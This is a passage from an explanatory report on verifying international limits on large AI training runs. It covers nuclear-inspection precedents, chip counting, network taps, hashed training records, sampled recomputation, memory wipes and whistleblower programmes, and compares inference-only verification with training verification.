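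*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most optimistic case, arguing that, with enough preparation, verifying large-scale AI training would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. Almost every country has disclosed where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Disclosing the locations of data centres would be less sensitive than disclosing those of weapon bases.

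Baker divides nuclear agreements into those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest widely used verification system in each group has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but he found at most a few known attempts at serious violations in each group, and undetected failures would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did fail. Before 1991, for example, inspectors concentrated on Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon at undeclared ones.

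His conclusion also depends on engineers first finding affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited system that they could later expand. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose lead author is Baker, still listed many of the necessary technologies as unbuilt or untested.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, considers it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, because countries are really competing over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against counting "AI systems" like missiles, but a weaker one against inspecting training runs, since inspectors can measure chips and energy. NIPP's point about competition does suggest that governments will resist giving rivals a close look at either.

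### What carries over and what needs a substitute

| Practice in military inspections | How well it works for training runs | What inspectors would need instead or as well |
|---|---|---|
| Counting declared weapons | Well, if they count chips | Serial numbers and sales records, because chips look alike |
| Finding undeclared sites from outside | Well for large data centres, poorly for small or scattered ones | Tracking of chip sales; tips from employees |
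| Arriving at short notice | Well for hardware, poorly for data | Records that the operator cannot secretly change |
| Identifying a weapon by its shape or radiation | Poorly | A way to check what the chips computed |
| Verifying that a weapon has gone | Poorly, because copies may survive | Checks before and during training |
| Questioning people at the site | Partly, since the engineers may be elsewhere | Access to the developer's staff and records |
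| Shielding unrelated secrets | The principle carries over, but covers and closed doors cannot hide what is in shared data | Tools that reveal only whether the operator complied |

Governments could introduce the practices that already work before the substitutes are ready. Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. An AI agreement could likewise begin with chip counts and protected records. Inspectors could use chip counts to work out how large a run a site could have carried out, but they would have to check the records against the computation itself to establish what the site actually ran.

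## How inspectors could check a training run

Suppose inspectors have the right to enter the data centre where the hypothetical run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP is half finished. To check the run, they would have to count the chips, secure the building, obtain a record of what the chips have done, test that record, and then look for any computing it omits. They can do much of the early work with guards, cameras and serial numbers, but most of the tools for the later steps are still prototypes or designs.

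### Counting the chips and securing the site

Inspectors start by comparing the serial numbers in the sales records and the operator's register with those on the chips. If they match, the chip count gives an upper limit on the site's computing that doesn't depend on what the developer has said about its runs. A site with 20,000 H100s running at 60% of peak speed, the top of the usual range, can perform about 10^24 FLOP a day. It could therefore pass the European threshold in about ten days and the American ones in a little over three months.

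This limit holds only if the hardware matches its label. In the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes that a government will distrust any chip it did not make, even after inspecting it. Nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip is free of sabotage.

Inspectors then need to know every way that data can leave the building. In Cankaya's plan, they continuously monitor the perimeter, the cables on their own equipment, and which machines visitors touch. Sensors detect radio signals or sounds that could carry data through the walls, and send the inspectors only an alarm. Five of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include tamper-proof cameras.

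Inspectors at a secure site have a known set of cables to watch. The remaining uncertainty is largely about people, since a bribed guard could let someone carry out a finished model on a portable drive. The host, meanwhile, worries that inspectors will steal secrets. Cankaya suggests that the host could insist on teams of people from varied backgrounds who watch one another.

### What goes into a training record

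A developer can document a run by saving the code, the training data in the order it was used, the random numbers used, and checkpoints at regular intervals. To allow training to resume exactly, each checkpoint must include the model's parameters and usually some values that the training software carries from step to step.

*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, divides a run of N steps into intervals of s steps. A run of a million steps with s = 100 has 10,000 intervals. Each interval ends at the checkpoint where the next one begins, so a developer who falsifies a checkpoint has to explain both the interval that ends there and the one that starts there.

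The developer can at first give inspectors a hash of these records instead of the records themselves. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so once inspectors hold the hash, the developer can't rewrite the record without their noticing. *SciCheck* (2026) combines the hashes of many checkpoints into one code and requires a blueprint of the data, model design and training procedure before training starts.

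Yonadav Shavit described an influential early version of such a system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would occasionally save a hash of the parameters they were working on. Inspectors would later read these hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for them. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the training to test the record. Because the hashes would come from the chips, a run missing from the developer's records would leave hashes that the developer could not explain.

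Shavit's scheme depended on chips with trustworthy logging built in. Several of the 2026 designs instead use equipment outside the chips to gather evidence, so that operators can add the equipment to existing data centres.

### Evidence from the network and from the chips

Inspectors could gather evidence outside the chips by putting a network tap, a device that copies passing data, on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a design for sites with about 100,000 chips or more. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the data and must later produce whatever the inspectors ask to check.

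An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, lets the operator see exactly what goes to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only hashes. An operator could hide secret messages in the timing of data packets or in the unused parts of their headers, so the device also changes the timing and replaces those header values with random numbers that both sides help generate.

A tap at the boundary reliably records what crosses it. It doesn't stop a forbidden run inside, but it does make the trained model hard to send out. If the operator could still leak one kilobit per second, sending the hypothetical model's 800 gigabytes would take about 200 years. A secret training method takes far less data to describe and could leak in minutes.

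To see the training itself, inspectors would need taps on the network that connects the chips. Much of the equipment is already on sale, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Stock-trading networks use programmable taps, and the technology can handle 800 gigabits per second or more. But engineers have not yet established whether optical splitters will work on the connections between AI chips.

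Chips can also provide evidence through attestation, a signed statement about what they are or have run. A chip with a built-in secret key can check its software when it starts and sign a hash of what it loaded. Inspectors compare that hash with an approved list. Some of these features are already common because they protect companies against hackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says they could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

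But a signature proves little to a government that distrusts the chip's maker. China, for example, would have to believe that an American company had not kept a copy of the keys or built in a way to forge statements. Older chips without suitable security might need replacing. Inspectors also can't tell what unfamiliar software does from its hash, so somebody would have to examine the software itself.

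### Running parts of the training again

Inspectors test a training record by loading a saved checkpoint, repeating the recorded steps and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. They don't have to repeat the whole run, because checking a random sample of its segments will usually expose a record with many false parts.

Suppose the invented run's record has a million segments, each covering about nine seconds of training, and 1% of them are false. If inspectors repeat 300 random segments, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, because the chance of picking none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Repeating 300 segments takes 0.03% of the original run's compute, and 1,000 H100s could do this in about 15 hours.

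The calculation assumes that inspectors chose segments at random and that the developer committed to the record before learning which ones they would choose. It also assumes that repeating a segment always exposes a false record and never fails an honest one. The record must also cover all the computing at the site, because every check could pass even if the developer trained a second, unrecorded model on the same chips.

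Shorter segments take less computation to check but increase the amount of data a developer has to store. A checkpoint of the 400-billion-parameter model, including the extra values needed to resume training, could take up about 5.6 terabytes. A million of them would require 5.6 million terabytes. With 10,000 longer segments, storage falls to 56,000 terabytes, but the same 300 checks would occupy 1,000 H100s for about two months. A developer could instead store a checkpoint for every hundredth segment and recreate the others on request, provided its repeat runs match the originals.

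*SciCheck* notes that repeating a training procedure from different random starting parameters produces a different, equally valid model. Starting from a saved checkpoint removes that problem, but small differences remain because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *SciCheck* therefore accepts results within a tolerance and uses statistical tests to judge whether the run looks like genuine training.

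*Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (2024) tries to control those hardware differences and describes a way to find where two versions of a run diverge. The developer and an auditor compare their results at the halfway point. If these match, the runs must diverge in the second half, which they divide again. For a run of a million steps, they need only about 20 comparisons to find the first step that differs.

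Any tolerance for error leaves some room to cheat, but too little causes false alarms. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails because of a hardware fault, 300 checks have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that inspectors who treat every fault as a violation will wreck an agreement, while a host that can blame every violation on a fault has little to fear. The two sides would have to test the system together beforehand to learn which errors are normal, and agree on what further evidence inspectors may see after a failed check.

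### Keeping the records secret during the test

Whoever repeats the training needs the code, the data and the parameters, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. To protect them, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) proposes a mutually verified data centre. Both sides would vet the building and its machines. The developer would send its confidential records there, the machines would run the agreed checks, and only agreed answers would leave, such as whether a segment matched or a total was below the limit.

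The hard part is finding computers that both sides trust. Cankaya's draft proposes running the same check on separate computers from different suppliers and comparing the answers, so that each side can rely on its own hardware instead of a chip they both trust. The computers have no outside connection, and their memory is wiped so that no secrets remain on them. Each side still has to trust the physical barriers that keep the other side's hardware from leaking data.

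Three hundred yes-or-no test results contain at most 300 bits of information, about as much as 37 letters of text. That is too little to steal a model, but a dishonest test program could use its answers to leak a few facts about the training method, so the developer needs to read the program before it runs.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a shared facility. The developer would run a calculation and publish a mathematical proof that it did so correctly, without revealing the parameters. The obstacle has been the amount of computing required. *Verde* (2025) reported that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original calculation, and that proving a single training step for a small, 125-million-parameter model took about 15 minutes.

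The computing needed for such proofs has since fallen sharply for inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. In tests on a model with 400 billion parameters, the system needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and a checker could verify the proof of a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds. If inspectors demanded proofs for one random reply in 10,000, total computing for inference would rise by about 0.7%.

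FlashProve doesn't cover training, which also involves working backwards through the model and changing its parameters. A proof about one reply also doesn't show what else the chips were doing. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that similar proofs could work for training. They note that enforcement of today's compute thresholds relies on self-reporting because no technical method of verifying training exists yet.

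### Looking for computing that the record leaves out

A developer could pass every recomputation check and still hide a large run by understating how efficiently its chips work. In the hypothetical run, the developer reports using 20,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed for 104 days. If the chips really achieved 50%, they could complete the recorded training in 83 days, leaving 21 days for a second run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the same efficiency. Repeating the recorded segments would not reveal the second run, because the developer really did perform them.

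Inspectors need an independent estimate of how much work the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining power readings with a model of how efficiently a given cluster should run a given program. If the recorded work accounts for only part of the expected computing, the operator has to explain the rest. But a hidden run that fills the gaps between recorded steps may draw about as much power as legitimate training. How to estimate the cluster's efficiency is also an open research problem.

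Inspectors could also wipe the machines' memory. A hidden training run has to store its partly trained model between steps, and wiping every machine at once would destroy that model unless the operator had copied it elsewhere.

*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, explains how inspectors can check that a machine's memory has been wiped. Inspectors send the machine a random number, which it uses to calculate enough values to fill its memory. They then ask for the values at random locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply. If the machine had kept other data at one of those locations, it would have to recalculate the missing value. In Amodo's tests, a processor could calculate about 41,000 hashes in a millisecond, too few to recreate a missing value, which would take at least 65,536.

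Extrapolating from tests on Nvidia's H200 chips, Amodo estimates that wiping a tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours if the disks are included. A monthly wipe would therefore use 0.1% of the site's computing time without the disks and 3% with them. Amodo is considering data centres that keep disks separate from the trays. In either case, the wipe would leave untouched a small part of the memory that contains the operating system and drivers, which Amodo hopes to keep below one gigabyte.

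### Sites that nobody declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that the system can still work if one fails. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors can't install power meters at sites they haven't found, so much of the verification of undeclared sites depends on the last three layers.

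A whistleblower programme needs a safe way to report a violation, a reward or protection for the person reporting it, and limits on what they may disclose. Inspectors still have to check any lead it produces. The programme's success depends on how many people know about a secret training run and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that somebody reports it is 87% if 200 people know, but 18% if only 20 do. Automation could weaken the programme by reducing the number of people a secret run needs.

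Inspectors could interview engineers separately about which projects they worked on and which chips they used, then look for contradictions or for computing that nobody can explain. But the engineers may have rehearsed their answers, and a government could threaten their families. Better lie detection might help, but it would be easy to abuse.

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants or break into computers without the host's permission. They may find a hidden site sooner than inspectors would, but other governments can't easily check their claims. If each of the three layers had an independent 50% chance of finding a site, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But a small, loyal team working under strict secrecy could evade all three at once, so the real chance of missing the site would be higher.

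Even a small share of hidden chips may matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal under which the United States and China could each be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were at monitored sites. If a country had a million H100-equivalents, the other 1.5% would be 15,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in under three weeks.

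### Approved models or limits on training

Researchers disagree about whether to prepare first for inference-only verification or training verification. Inference-only verification allows monitored chips to run approved models but not to train anything. Training verification allows training and checks that it stays within agreed restrictions, such as a limit on total FLOP.

Checking that chips run only inference is simpler than checking a training run. Inspectors hold hashes of the approved models, choose a past exchange at random, run the same model on the same question and see whether the reply matches. This takes seconds of computing and requires no training checkpoints. An inference-only rule also needs no compute threshold, because a training run of any size on the monitored chips would violate it.

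Restricting how fast machines can exchange data could make cheating harder still, and Scher and Thiergart explored networking equipment that does this. Suppose each rack could send only 10 megabytes per second. A reply of 1,000 tokens, at roughly 200 bytes per token including packaging, would take 0.02 seconds to send. In ordinary training, racks have to share updates to the model at every step, and one update to 400 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 11 hours. Developers can compress updates and send them less often, so this limit would slow training but might not stop it.

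Inference and training are harder to tell apart in reinforcement learning, because most of the computing may go into having a model attempt tasks, which looks like ordinary use. A developer could generate millions of attempts on monitored chips with an approved model, then use the results to train a new model on a few hidden chips. Inspectors would find that every reply was genuine, so they would also have to ask who received the replies and why, which means looking at users' data.

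In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Lui sees growing interest in verifying inference first. Lui's example is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would start with inference-only verification and add verified training later. Lui supports continued work on verifying inference but warns against staking most technical and political effort on it. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

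The case for building inference checks first is strongest if governments want a pause soon. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a self-described non-expert argues that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inference checks would let companies switch the chips back on to serve customers. But governments may be more willing to accept a limit on training than a complete pause. If only inference checks existed when they agreed to one, negotiators would have no good way to verify that limit.

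Starting with inference verification doesn't have to delay training verification for long, because both need secure sites, network taps, hashed records and random checks. Training verification also needs reliable repeat runs and a way to store or recreate huge numbers of checkpoints. Researchers could work on those now, before the inference system is finished.

### What engineers have built so far

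By the second half of 2026, engineers had begun testing some of this work on hardware. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a method for checking inference, so it will not show that inspectors can verify training.

The start-up Lucid Computing is running a separate test on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. This is more demanding than an ordinary demonstration, because a method that works when everyone cooperates may fail when an operator tries to cheat.

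Many other parts are at an earlier stage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have specified their boundary device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *Fides*, a paper on an open-source software testbed, cites an assessment by Amodo that found only four of 17 necessary engineering projects were active.

Estimates of when the tools will be ready deserve caution. Astral Codex Ten said in July that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years, and disclosed that it had recently recommended grants to organisations developing that technology. A year earlier, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, so governments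 could begin with those and with chip counts.

### Checking without a run's size, and the cost of smaller runs

Inspectors can use most of these methods, such as counting chips, tapping a cable or repeating a recorded segment, without first knowing how large a run is. Cankaya argues that knowing a run's total FLOP is not enough to tell whether a developer has followed other rules, such as using only approved models. The draft system would instead identify every pass of data through a model. Inspectors could then calculate the run's size from that evidence if a rule required it.

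Another approach is to account for all of a company's computing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs such accounts, because a company can use computers that nobody is effectively monitoring to break almost any restriction.

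In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log each workload in GPU-hours, and argue that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to detect a company moving half its chips from research to customer service, but not to rule out a single large training run. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, an error of 6% of the total could conceal the work of 60,000 chips. Over 104 days at 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the American threshold.

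Inspectors can find smaller runs by recomputing random segments, but they must check more segments as the runs get smaller. The table assumes that the site with 20,000 H100s hides a run by filing false segments in its place, and that the record contains a million segments.

| Hidden run | Share of the site's recorded computing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding it | Computing to repeat, as a share of the original |
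|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% | 29 | 0.003% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.4% | 215 | 0.02% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.14% | About 2,160 | 0.2% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.014% | About 21,600 | 2.2% |

A hidden run one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many checks to find. Even the last row requires a manageable amount of computing, but false alarms increase in proportion to the number of checks. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails, 21,600 checks will produce about 22 failures for inspectors to investigate, of which perhaps only two or three will be real.

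Physical security becomes expensive much sooner as clusters get smaller. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At 2025 prices, 20,000 H100s cost about $625 million, so the budget would be between $6 million and $62 million. For a cluster of 16 H100s, it would be between $5,000 and $50,000, which would not pay for guards around the clock. To monitor such small clusters, governments could move the chips into larger shared facilities, as the MIRI treaty would require, or replace permanent monitoring with occasional random visits.
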